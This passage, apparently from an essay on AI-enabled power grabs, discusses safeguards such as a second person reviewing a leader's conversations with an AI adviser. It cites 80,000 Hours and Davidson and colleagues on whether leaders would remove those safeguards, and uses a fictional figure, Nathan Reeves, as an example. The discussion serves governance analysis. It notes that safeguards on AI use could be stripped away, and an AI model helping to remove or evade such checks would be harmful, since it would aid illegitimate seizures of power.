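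80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that got in their way. Davidson and colleagues accept this but expect even modest safeguards to help. If a leader removed the safeguards, other powerful people would lose information or influence, so they would have reason to object. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that cost little and did not slow research.

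Their best argument is that many people who might seize power would not start out intending to. If a second person had been reading the fictional Nathan Reeves's conversations with his AI adviser, Reeves might never have formed a plan.
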